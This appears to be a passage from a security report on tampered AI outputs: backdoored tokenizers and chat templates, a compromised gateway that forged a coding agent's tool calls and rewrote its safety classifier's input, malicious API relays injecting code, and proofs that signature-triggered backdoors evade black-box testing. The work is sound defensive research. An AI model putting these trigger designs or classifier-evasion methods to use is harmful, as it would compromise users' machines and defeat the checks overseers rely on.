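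A few months later, the same researcher got a similar result without adding any logic, by changing single entries in the table that turns a model's tokens into text (Divyanshu, 2026, *Tokenizer Tampering*). An attacker could make such a change in a public model repository. NVIDIA points out that write access to the local folder where the software keeps its copy is also enough.

In the first of three examples, the token that appears in every web address became a longer string that sent requests through the attacker's server. In the second, the command for listing files became one that deleted a file of stored secrets. The third changed the bracket that closes a list of tool calls, so every list gained an extra call, which sent the machine's credentials to the attacker while the requested action ran as usual.

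A changed table entry applies wherever its token appears, so these edits are easier to notice than the graph edit. The altered web addresses also appear in ordinary conversation, and in the second example the deletion command appeared in the model's report to the user. Closing brackets are common in code and prose, so the third edit would presumably leave odd text in many answers unrelated to tools, but Divyanshu did not measure any of these effects.

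### Forged tool calls from a compromised gateway

Obsidian Security's June 2026 demonstration is the most direct case of the attack as this report defines it. The researchers changed what a commercial coding agent did by replacing a step in widely used gateway software, without altering the model or its files.

The researchers started with an ordinary user's account on a LiteLLM gateway and used three linked flaws to take over its server. The first let them create a key with access to administrators' functions. LiteLLM fixed all three in version 1.83.14, released on 25 April 2026, about nine weeks after the researchers reported them.

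Once they controlled the server, they registered a callback. The victim was a developer using Claude Code through the gateway, in a mode where an automatic classifier approves each action instead of the developer. When the developer typed "hello", the model replied normally, but the callback replaced the reply with a tool call.

Claude Code then sent the action to the classifier for a safety check. That request also passed through the gateway, where the callback rewrote its context to make the action appear acceptable. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the attacker remote control of the developer's computer. The callback also removed traces of the forged call from later requests.

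The failure of the safety check matters more for pipeline design than the forged call. The classifier may have classified its input correctly, but the attacker controlled that input. A check on the same output path as the thing it checks adds little protection against a replaced step on that path.

Obsidian Security showed one successful attack but reported neither a success rate nor any test of a trigger condition. The callback could read every prompt, so adding a condition would have been easy, but the demonstration doesn't show how long a conditional version would go unnoticed.

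### Hidden weaknesses in working code

Luo and colleagues measured what happens after an altered answer reaches an agent. They ran their own relay using new-api, a popular open-source program, and tested three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two models with downloadable weights, from the GLM and MiniMax families. The attacker in these experiments is the relay's operator, who changes only the part of the answer that the agent executes.

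The main experiment used bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites, in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Each model had to fix the bugs, and Django's public tests checked whether the fixes worked. The researchers added a security check, hidden from the developer in the scenario, for a specific weakness. Their relay then edited the model's fix to introduce that weakness while trying to keep the code working. This was feasible for 12 of the 18 bugs they considered, which gave 60 runs across the five models.

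The edit can be as small as one line. For one of the bugs, the correct fix kept a line that neutralises any code in users' text before a web page displays it. The relay changed that line to mark the text as already safe, so an attacker could plant a script that would run in other people's browsers. All the unit tests passed, and Claude Code reported a verified fix. The result was the same with all five models.

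The second experiment used 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming problems. For comparison, the researchers also tried two other attacks, a prompt injection and a relay that altered the request sent to the model instead of the model's answer.

| Condition | Django: passed public tests | Django: failed hidden security check | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: weakness present in solutions that passed |
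|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Relay alters the answer | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

Luo and colleagues give slightly different figures elsewhere for two of the comparison values, 61.0% for the share of unaltered Django fixes that passed and 12.4% for prompt injection on APPS. Neither difference affects the main result.

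The 69.0% covers only the runs in which the relay forced an edit, so it isn't the share of all Django bugs that a relay could exploit. The paper's introduction describes the public tests as still passing when these failures occurred, but only 51.7% of the same runs passed those tests. These two figures show only that between 20.7% and 51.7% of the runs both passed the tests and failed the security check. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 69.0% is 57.6% to 77.4%.

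On APPS, 99.7% of the solutions that passed their tests contained the weakness, so this figure does combine the two conditions. As a share of all APPS problems, including those the models failed to solve, the figure is 72.6%. Neither number estimates how likely a relay is to attack, because the researchers' relay inserted the weakness deliberately. They measured how often the edited program still passed its tests, which was nearly as often as an unedited one.

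The public tests missed the weakness because they check how a program handles ordinary input, which the edits didn't change. The developer's other usual evidence, such as the list of changed lines and the agent's report on its work, gave no warning either. A reviewer who knew Django well could still have spotted the unsafe line in the example above, but the researchers assumed a developer who relies on the tests and the agent's report.

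### Why the comparison with prompt injection misleads

The same paper reports tests on Agent Security Bench, which gives agents tasks in ten roles, such as finance and healthcare, and measures how often an attacker can divert them. Altering the answer diverted the agent in 89.1% of tasks, averaged over the five models, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection in the user's request and 28.1% for injection through the material the agent reads.

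The two attacks face different obstacles, so these results don't show that altering answers is twice as powerful. A prompt injection works only if the model follows instructions it has been trained to refuse, and the 42.6% measures how often that happened. The relay edits the answer after the model has finished, so it works whether or not the model would follow such instructions. Luo and colleagues make this point and say the comparison isn't like for like. The attackers also start with different access, since the prompt injector can only write text that the model will read, while the relay attacker already controls the connection.

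A fairer comparison keeps the attacker at the relay, which diverted the agent in 98.9% of tasks by altering requests and in 89.1% by altering answers. On the Django and APPS tasks, altering answers diverted the agent more often. Which attack works better therefore depends on the task, and securing only the answers leaves requests open to tampering.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers tasks such as banking and travel booking, altered answers achieved the attacker's goal in 72.5% of cases, and the user's own task still succeeded in 50.3%. Under prompt injection, the user's task succeeded in only 11.4%. The difference matters for detection because a user whose task succeeds has less reason to investigate.

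### Whether coding agents block an injected command

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether the agent itself would stop a bad tool call. They wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each for running harmful code, writing buggy code, stealing data and installing compromised packages. They connected four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) to a relay they controlled and gave the agents three real bug-fixing tasks.

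Each run contained one injected call, at a randomly chosen point. With 400 calls and three tasks, each configuration had 1,200 runs. The relay altered answers in four ways, from replacing the whole answer to regenerating it so that the explanation matched the injected action.

None of the agents blocked an injected call before running it, under any of the four methods or in the more cautious settings that Fu and colleagues tried. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and an injected call never passes through the model. Other settings sent approval requests to an automatic reviewer through the same relay, as in Obsidian Security's demonstration. The researchers left out settings that ask a person to approve each action, so the result doesn't cover a developer who reads every command.

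A reviewer with a direct connection to its own model did better, stopping between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewer and the method of alteration. A list of permitted websites and packages stopped between 30.8% and 44.1%.

Fu and colleagues also measured whether the injected call interfered with the agent's assigned task, but only for Claude Code with whole-answer replacement. The task success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have missed the injected call.

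Two features of the design limit that finding. The researchers tested only three tasks, although they ran each one many times. The relay also replayed recorded model answers wherever it didn't inject a call, so that the injected call would be the only difference between runs. A live model would have seen the result of the injected command and might have reacted to it in a way that helped or harmed the outcome.

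### Measured triggers on the input side

The largest test of a dormant trigger used a chat template, a small program distributed with a model that arranges a conversation into the input format the model learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered this program so that it added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. The attacker only has to publish a copy of a model with the altered template and wait for people to download it.

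For questions of fact, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested 18 models on the clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, using 500 questions in each of the four conditions. This design separates the effect of the attack from any effect of the phrase itself.

Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template to 14.8% when the altered template and the phrase were both present. When only one of them was present, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers read naturally. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

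Agents showed the same pattern, but less uniformly. On AgentDojo, the triggered template achieved the attacker's goal in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower because the model often focused on the user's task in its reasoning or reached its length limit before finishing, not because it deliberately refused.

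Fogel and colleagues also tested a trigger that arises naturally. They altered the template of a model that drove a web-browsing agent so that the hidden instruction appeared when the page required a card number and security code. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a checkout.

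The evidence about dormancy also applies to replaced post-processing steps. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, just as a replaced step returns g(y, c) when T is false. The small changes in accuracy without the trigger are therefore noise, and a replaced output step should show no larger changes. The evidence that ordinary phrases and situations can serve as triggers applies too.

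The template attack's success rates don't carry over to replaced output steps. A template attack works only if the model follows the hidden instruction, which is why it failed so often with Qwen3-8B. A replaced output step doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, so it could change the answer every time. However, the template attack gets the model to generate a convincing wrong answer for each question. A simple output step can swap "approve" for "reject", but it would need another model or a stock of prepared answers to produce a believable false biography of Tesla.

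An altered template also leaves different evidence from a replaced step, because the model's raw output is already wrong and every later step processes it correctly. A recomputation check, which runs a trusted copy of a post-processing step on the recorded raw output, would find no discrepancy.

### Which experiments tested a trigger

| Experiment | When the change applied | Results without the trigger | Scale |
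|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Sleepy Pickle | Timezone in one example, a secret word in another, every summary in the third | Not measured | Three demonstrations |
| Wickens and colleagues, first graph edits | Red pixels, certain model outputs or a trigger word | Labels unchanged on the images shown | Up to 11 pairs of images |
| Ring and Divyanshu, person detector | Red square | Accuracy unchanged at 76.77% | One small classifier |
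| Divyanshu, Phi-4 graph | Web address in a tool call | Not measured | Two demonstrations |
| Divyanshu, tokenizer | Every use of the changed token | Not measured | Three demonstrations |
| Obsidian Security, gateway callback | No condition reported | Not measured | One demonstration |
| Luo and colleagues, relay | Every answer chosen for editing | No trigger tested | Five models; 60 Django runs and 500 APPS problems |
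| Fu and colleagues, relay | One random point in each run | No trigger tested | 1,200 runs per configuration |
| Fogel and colleagues, chat template | Trigger phrase or checkout page | Accuracy within 1.7 points on average | 18 models; 500 questions per condition |

The studies that measured how altered answers harmed a user's work forced the alteration. The studies that measured dormancy looked only at a small image classifier or at the input side. None tested a replaced output step that stayed dormant until its trigger appeared among thousands of ordinary requests, while someone tried to detect it.

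The existing numbers allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer team sent 10,000 bug-fixing requests similar to the Django ones through a relay that altered one answer in 1,000. Of the 10 altered fixes, about seven would fail the hidden security check, at a rate of 69.0%. One of the ten would probably have failed anyway, since 10.5% of the unaltered fixes did, so the attack would add about six insecure fixes to the roughly 1,050 caused by the models' own mistakes. A team that tracked its overall rate of insecure fixes would have almost no chance of seeing the difference, even with a perfect security check on every fix.

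## How often altered outputs have been found in live services

Laboratory experiments can't show how often anyone uses a replaced step against real users. Most of the field evidence comes from third-party relays, because researchers can open an account with a relay, send it requests and examine the responses, which they can't do with an insurer's internal pipeline.

Two groups tested relays in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One found malicious code in tool calls from nine of 428 relays. The other confirmed none in 3,332 answers from a sample of 20 relays.

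### Nine injecting relays among 428

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 relays and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. The paid relays came from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops hosted on Shopify.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the test. The researchers opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious commands could do no damage. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that involved running shell commands, installing packages and editing files. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate agent then classified the suspicious cases as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

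A relay counted as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. This definition excludes harmless reformatting, false statements in the text, and subtle weaknesses in working code, like those Luo and colleagues inserted in their experiments. If the analysis agent classified the cases correctly, the count is therefore a minimum for altered outputs of all kinds in this sample.

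One of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) and eight of the free ones (2.0%) met the definition. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1% to 18% for the paid rate and 0.9% to 3.9% for the free rate. The paid sample is too small to tell whether paying for a relay makes it safer.

Two of the eight free relays injected code only under a trigger condition. One began after the first 50 requests, so a shorter test would have missed it. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking a person, so nobody would normally see a command before it ran.

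These two relays are the clearest field evidence of a replaced step with a trigger condition. Liu and colleagues caution that relays may have other trigger conditions that the tests never met. A relay that targeted one customer, for example, would have counted as clean.

The count also doesn't show who inserted the code, because any relay further along the chain could have rewritten the tool call. Several of the nine could share one malicious supplier.

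### Why the sample doesn't represent enterprise gateways

Liu and colleagues studied cheap, publicly available relays. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs, sub2api or new-api. The study excluded enterprise gateways and invitation-only services.

A user of a free relay often doesn't know who runs it, and the operator has to cover its costs somehow. A company that runs its own gateway, or has a contract with a known supplier, faces different risks, such as a compromised package or a stolen administrator account. The 2% rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for enterprise gateways or to conclude that they are safer.

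The public market for relays is large. In September 2026, the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the count later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*). About 87% of the first 10,867 ran sub2api, so the free relays that Liu and colleagues studied resemble this population at least in their software.

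The researchers used 428 relays that they could find and buy, not a random sample. The evidence therefore doesn't support applying the 2% rate to all 80,000 relays, which would give 1,600 injecting relays. A random sample of 428 would have been large enough for a useful estimate.

### No confirmed injection in 3,332 answers

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays in October 2026. They found candidates through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. Each relay had to offer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, publish its prices, have an English interface and accept a credit card or PayPal with a deposit of no more than $15. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more.

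The researchers looked for injected content by sending each relay requests for code and setup instructions. Software searched the answers for misspelled package names, unfamiliar web domains, dangerous commands and encoded text. It flagged 91 of the 3,332 relay answers, and the researchers judged all 91 benign after reading them in context. Most were legitimate packages, well-known example addresses or errors by the software.

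If the answers were independent, this result would put the rate of detectable injection below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues point out that repeated prompts to the same relay aren't independent, and that they don't know what share of real injections their screens would catch.

They did find another problem with requests that declared a dummy tool but included a setting that barred the model from calling any tools. In the first round of tests, four relays returned a total of 30 calls to the dummy tool anyway, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round, 11 to 18 days later.

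The cause is unknown. A relay could have lost the setting while converting the request between formats, or the service behind the relay could have ignored the setting. A relay could also have added the calls, although an attacker would gain nothing from calling a tool that does nothing. The finding shows that a restriction in a request may have no effect when the request passes through a relay, but it isn't evidence of malicious injection.

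### How both results can be right

Chance alone could explain much of the difference. Wu and colleagues screened answers from 19 of their 20 relays in the first round. If 2.1% of all relays injected code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random group of 19 would include no such relay about two-thirds of the time. Finding none among 19 is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. The 0.09% limit applies to the share of answers, but a buyer choosing a relay needs to know the share of relays that inject code.

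The two groups also sampled different markets. Wu and colleagues excluded relays that had no English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, while Liu and colleagues bought mainly from Chinese-language sellers. The relays in Liu and colleagues' sample may have had more dishonest operators.

The workloads differed even more. Liu and colleagues ran a working agent whose tool calls a relay could rewrite. Wu and colleagues sent standalone requests and executed nothing, so a relay that rewrites only an agent's commands would have had little to rewrite. Their requests also couldn't have met the condition of an unattended session on a Rust or Go project. The requests might have met the 50-request condition, since Wu and colleagues scheduled up to 185 per model for each relay in each round.

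Wu and colleagues screened roughly 170 answers per relay over the two rounds, which would have made rare alterations hard to find. A relay that altered one answer in 1,000 at random would have had about an 84% chance of leaving all the screened answers unchanged.

Neither study would have detected every kind of alteration. For example, Luo and colleagues changed one line of a Django fix without adding a package, web address or suspicious command. That change would probably have passed Wu and colleagues' screens, and it wouldn't have met Liu and colleagues' definition of injection.

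### Altered content, substituted models and stolen credentials

Reports on malicious relays often combine three problems that need different evidence and different responses. China's Ministry of State Security, in *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), a public notice about AI relays, warns separately of weaker models sold as better ones, malicious code planted on users' devices, and leaked data. It gives no counts or named cases. The two field studies measured different parts of the problem:

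| Problem | Liu and colleagues, 428 relays | Wu and colleagues, 20 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Altered content | Nine relays injected code into tool calls | No confirmed injection; four relays returned disabled tool calls, cause unknown |
| Substituted model | Not reported | Nine relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's in the first round, cause unknown |
| Stolen credentials | Planted cloud credentials used after passing through 17 free relays; cryptocurrency taken after its key passed through one | Not measured |

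A relay that substitutes a cheaper model changes the raw output, and every later step may still work correctly. The relay probably does this to save money, and the customer gets worse answers in general rather than one chosen wrong answer. Wu and colleagues compared each relay's answers to factual and reasoning questions with the official model's. The answers differed at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

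Such a difference doesn't prove substitution, because hidden instructions, stricter refusals or stored answers could also cause it. But Wu and colleagues' calibration showed that a closely related cheaper model could replace a substantial share of answers undetected. In the second round, one relay returned both correct answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that the prize hadn't been awarded yet. This suggests that some requests went to an older model.

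Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. They could have added hidden instructions to the prompt or counted tokens differently. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, 2026) also examines whether gateways preserve the behaviour of the model behind them. Such studies are useful to buyers, but their results don't belong in a count of altered tool calls.

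A relay can steal credentials without changing any output, so checking answers would never reveal the theft. Liu and colleagues planted cloud-service keys in the traffic and monitored them for later use. Seventeen of the free relays handled a planted key that someone later used, and less than $50 in cryptocurrency was lost. The published totals don't show how many of these 17 relays also injected code, so adding them to the nine that did could count some relays twice.

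Liu and colleagues also set up weakly secured relays of their own as decoys. Other operators began sending their customers' traffic through them, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker could have run a command without needing a trigger condition or any other disguise. The decoys show how many users an attacker who controls a relay could harm, but not how many attackers are doing so.

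### Searching public model files for hidden conditions

Distributed model files can be searched differently, because anyone can download them and read their code. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, who works with the data analysis software company Splunk, looked for malicious chat templates. These are the small programs that Fogel and colleagues used to add hidden instructions to prompts.

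The survey covered models in GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights and chat template into one file. Hugging Face listed 156,838 of them in January 2026. Hodgkinson wrote a program that downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is, and loaded the results into Splunk's software. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 records, and further grouping reduced them to roughly 50 templates for inspection.

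Hodgkinson treated a template as suspicious if the version inside the file differed from the one on the model's public page, especially if the file's version contained extra instructions. The differences were stylistic or adapted the template to different software. Hodgkinson concluded that malicious templates were "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

Later figures weaken that conclusion. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files in April 2026, about 60 times as many as Hodgkinson inspected. The number of models had grown only to about 180,000, which can't explain the gap. The two surveys probably counted templates differently, but Hodgkinson doesn't explain how the grouping worked. If it merged nearly identical templates, a malicious copy could have been grouped with the original and missed. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor added fewer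 than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

The lack of warnings from Hugging Face isn't reassuring either. In a test, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to the platform and published security scan results for one. The scans didn't flag it. They look for malware and unsafe code, but a malicious template contains only ordinary text and conditions. At a November 2026 conference run by OWASP (2026), Fogel and Hofman announced a template scanner trained on a large collection of templates. Running it across the whole platform could give a firmer count.

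Chat templates act on the model's input, so even a complete survey of them would miss replaced post-processing steps. Hodgkinson didn't examine model graphs or the tables that turn tokens into text, both of which researchers have altered in experiments.

### What is known about organisations' own pipelines

The closest public cases are the two compromises of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. In both, attackers put malicious code into gateways that companies run themselves. The public accounts describe stolen credentials rather than altered answers, so neither case is a confirmed replacement of a post-processing step.

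Attackers are also looking for exposed gateways. The security firm GreyNoise set up a fake AI system and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one campaign, attackers tried to make the server connect to a machine they controlled. In another, they asked simple questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which models they could reach. The sessions show interest in gaining access, but the fake system had no real users whose answers attackers could have altered.

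Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most supply-chain incidents hit developers' everyday tools and public package collections, while altered model weights remain mainly a subject of research demonstrations. In the "Phantom Raven" campaign, for example, attackers published malicious packages under names that AI coding tools had invented, then waited for developers or agents to install them.

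Lee gives no figures and sells security products, but the LiteLLM cases fit this view. That view doesn't make replaced steps a separate, lesser concern, because a malicious package can also install a replaced step.

The low number of public cases is weak evidence of how often outputs are altered. Stolen credentials often come to light when someone uses them or a security firm finds them in an archive, but an altered insurance decision looks like an ordinary mistake unless someone compares it with the model's raw output. Even a company that discovered such a case might not publish it. Nobody can yet give a credible percentage for in-house pipelines.

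### Judging the risk for a particular deployment

The evidence is strongest for coding agents that use free public relays. If each relay independently has a 2% chance of being set up to inject code, an agent that rotates among ten of them has about an 18% chance of using at least one malicious relay. That relay would inject code only when its trigger condition is met.

For other deployments, the evidence supports only rough judgements:

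| Deployment | Closest field evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using a free public relay | Eight of 400 injected code | A measured risk, and high for software that can run commands |
| Agent using a cheap paid relay | One of 28 injected code | Probably similar; too few relays to show that paying helps |
| Relay with public prices and card payment | No confirmed injection in Wu and colleagues' sample | Possibly lower, but no test with a working agent |
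| Gateway run by the company itself | Two compromises of LiteLLM, with credential theft reported | Rate unknown; depends mainly on package updates and administrator access |
| Model file from a public repository | No malicious chat template among about 50 inspected | Apparently rare, but output components not surveyed |
| In-house classifier with its own threshold code | None | Rate unknown; depends on who can change the code |

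The insurer's pipeline fits several of these rows. Its claims classifier has no relay, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to it, and the main question is who can replace the threshold step. The claims assistant has a fallback relay, which carries a risk that researchers have observed in live services and can change a payment. The insurer therefore has good reason to deal with the relay first, even if it handles only a small share of requests.

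## Testing whether outputs have been altered

The most direct way to look for a replaced step is to send test requests through the live pipeline and check the outputs. Security testers call this black-box testing because they see the inputs and outputs but not the code in between.

The tester needs to know what the unaltered pipeline would have output for each input. Correct labels are a poor reference because the model also makes ordinary errors. If the insurer's classifier is right 95% of the time, it will get about 1,500 of 30,000 test claims wrong, and three altered decisions would be hard to find among them. A second copy of the whole pipeline, built from trusted components, is a better reference. It makes the same errors as the unaltered pipeline, so a difference between its outputs and those of the pipeline being tested suggests that something has changed.

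### How many tests are enough

Suppose each test request has the same probability p of meeting the trigger condition, independently of the others. The probability that all n tests miss it is

(1 − p)^n

The insurer's trigger affects 1 claim in 10,000. If the tester draws claims at random from real traffic, the chance of missing the trigger is 90% after 1,000 tests and 37% after 10,000. The tester needs about 30,000 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one that is affected. In general, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of claims affected.

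If a tester suspects that the trigger is a single value in one field, trying every value of that field takes fewer tests than random testing. For an insurer that works with 5,000 garages, one test claim per garage is certain to include the targeted garage code. But the replaced step may alter only approvals or only rejections, so each garage needs one claim that the unaltered pipeline would approve and one that it would reject. That makes 10,000 tests, a third as many as random testing needs. This approach becomes impractical when the trigger combines several fields. With 400 types of damage as well, there are 2 million pairs of garage and damage type to try.

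### Triggers that extra tests don't reach

In the formula, p is the chance that a test request meets the trigger condition. For some triggers p is zero, and it can be much lower than the share of real requests that meet the condition.

If the trigger is a date, every test run before that date will miss it. The tests aren't independent, so 30,000 tests in March are no more likely to detect a July trigger than one test is. A tester can set the clock forward on a copy of the pipeline, but this works only if the replaced step gets the time from that clock rather than from the request or another server.

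A trigger based on a request count has a similar effect, as with the relay that began injecting code only after 50 requests. Restarting the pipeline before a test can make this worse by resetting the count.

If the trigger depends on who sends the request, a test account may never receive an altered answer, even if the attacker alters every answer to one customer. Replaying real requests with the original customer's identifier can help, provided the replaced step can't distinguish a replay from the original.

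A secret value is the hardest trigger to test for, because the tester would have to guess it. An 80-bit code has about 1.2 × 10^24 possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this difficulty formally. In its scenario, a bank pays a dishonest outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank will test the classifier first, so the trigger has to go undetected in any test the bank might run.

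A simple checksum can serve as the trigger condition. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n bits, one per group. For each group, the checksum records whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. The trigger condition holds if these results match the secret pattern. For a randomly chosen pattern, any given input has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

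The checksum has a weakness, which is that anyone who reads the code learns the pattern and can use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which only the private key's holder can create. They treat the input as three parts: the ordinary content w, one bit b that states the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ that may hold a signature. If h is the original classifier, with outputs between −1 and 1, the altered classifier computes

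h′(w, b, σ) = (−1)^b if σ is a valid signature on (w, b), and h(w, b, σ) otherwise

The original classifier runs alongside a signature verifier. The verifier overrides the classifier's output only when it finds a valid signature, and then returns 1 or −1, whichever the attacker chose.

To distinguish h′ from h by sending queries, a tester has to find an input on which they differ. They can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and finding one without the private key means forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do this except with negligible probability, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. An efficient tester will therefore almost certainly get the same answers from both classifiers, whatever the queries. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, meaning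 functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Reading the altered classifier's code doesn't help anyone find a triggering input, because the code contains only the public key. Collecting triggering inputs doesn't help anyone find more, because old signatures don't help forge new ones. Reading the code could still reveal the signature verifier, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in this construction. They also describe backdoors that someone couldn't detect even by inspecting all the weights, but these apply to particular kinds of trained network and require tampering with the random numbers used in training.

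### Why the theorem covers a replaced step

The proof doesn't depend on how h works or where the verifier runs. The verifier could be part of the same neural network or a separate program that receives the output of an untouched model. In the second case, the altered classifier is a replaced post-processing step. The trigger condition T is "the request contains a valid signature", and the substitute a returns the answer the attacker chose. The theorem therefore applies to any threshold script, gateway callback or relay that can read the part of the request containing the signature. A threshold step that receives only a score couldn't use this trigger.

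The theorem applies only if the input has room for the signature, which is 512 bits long in the widely used Ed25519 scheme. A claim form with a few codes and amounts may be too small, but an attached photograph or a written description of the damage is large enough. The attacker also has to get a signed value into a request, which the garage's ordinary customers would never do by accident. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the insurer's attacker, whose trigger is a code that appears in 20 claims a day.

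The tester in the theorem sees only answers. An operator can also look for extra code on the server or time requests, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding the verifier that way. It does mean that no number of passed black-box tests can show that a pipeline is free of secret triggers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest disabling a trigger without finding it. The operator runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. The noise disables an ordinary signature because changing even one bit invalidates it. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can build in error correction so that the trigger survives. If a post-processing step has been replaced, the operator also has to add the noise before that step reads the request. If only the model's copy of the input is noisy, a transformer or callback can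 still read the signature in the original. Adding noise to a policy number or a garage code would also make the insurance claim meaningless.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that defenders can reconstruct one kind of backdoor trigger, but the theorem doesn't apply to replaced post-processing steps. It covers triggers that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training a model to recognise such a trigger is a way of learning the trigger condition, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the process and reconstruct it. A condition that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way.

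In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard. Someone who replaces a post-processing step writes the trigger condition directly as code, so no model has to learn it. Kaneko's theorem excludes directly planted conditions and systems that rely on outside components.

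### Compiled models and the same problem

*ImpNet* makes a related claim about its compiler backdoor, which is triggered by a pattern of repetition, such as the word "and" appearing seven times at particular intervals in a text. Even a tester who knew the number of repetitions and the maximum gap of nine tokens would have 9^7 (about 4.8 million) possible patterns to check. The chosen pattern appeared nowhere in Wikipedia. In the paper's experiments, the attack worked every time the trigger was present, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

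The text trigger is easier to find than the paper's term "blackbox-undetectable" suggests. Someone testing a classifier that processes 1,000 texts a second could try all 4.8 million patterns in about 80 minutes, and the paper describes this level of secrecy as enough to stop a casual defender. Only the 300-bit image trigger has too many possible patterns to guess. The argument also relies on the number of possible triggers rather than on signatures, so someone who extracted the pattern from the compiled code could use it.

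Standard software tests don't find the *ImpNet* backdoor. Metamorphic testing, for example, changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. This finds compiler bugs but misses *ImpNet* because neither version of the input contains the trigger.

Inspecting the machine code is difficult too. In a compiled copy of BERT, an older language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. The paper concludes that someone who knew exactly what to look for might find it, but that detection is intractable in general. A 30-line replacement for a threshold script is much easier to read, so the difficulty of inspecting a compiled model doesn't show how hard the rest of the output path is to inspect.

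### Recomputing real outputs

A recomputation check avoids having to guess the trigger, because it uses real requests. An attack that harms anyone must alter real outputs, and those outputs then conflict with the record. The check has three parts:

- Record the raw output and everything else the step reads, before the step runs.
- Record what the recipient actually received.
- Run a trusted copy of the step on the recorded values, on a separate machine, and compare the result with the delivered output.

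For example, the insurer's model gives a claim a raw score of 0.80. The trusted calibration table converts this to 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the trusted copy returns "approve". If the payment system received "reject", something between the model and the payment system changed the decision. One such mismatch is enough to show that an output was altered, whether the trigger was a garage code, a date, a customer's name or a secret signature.

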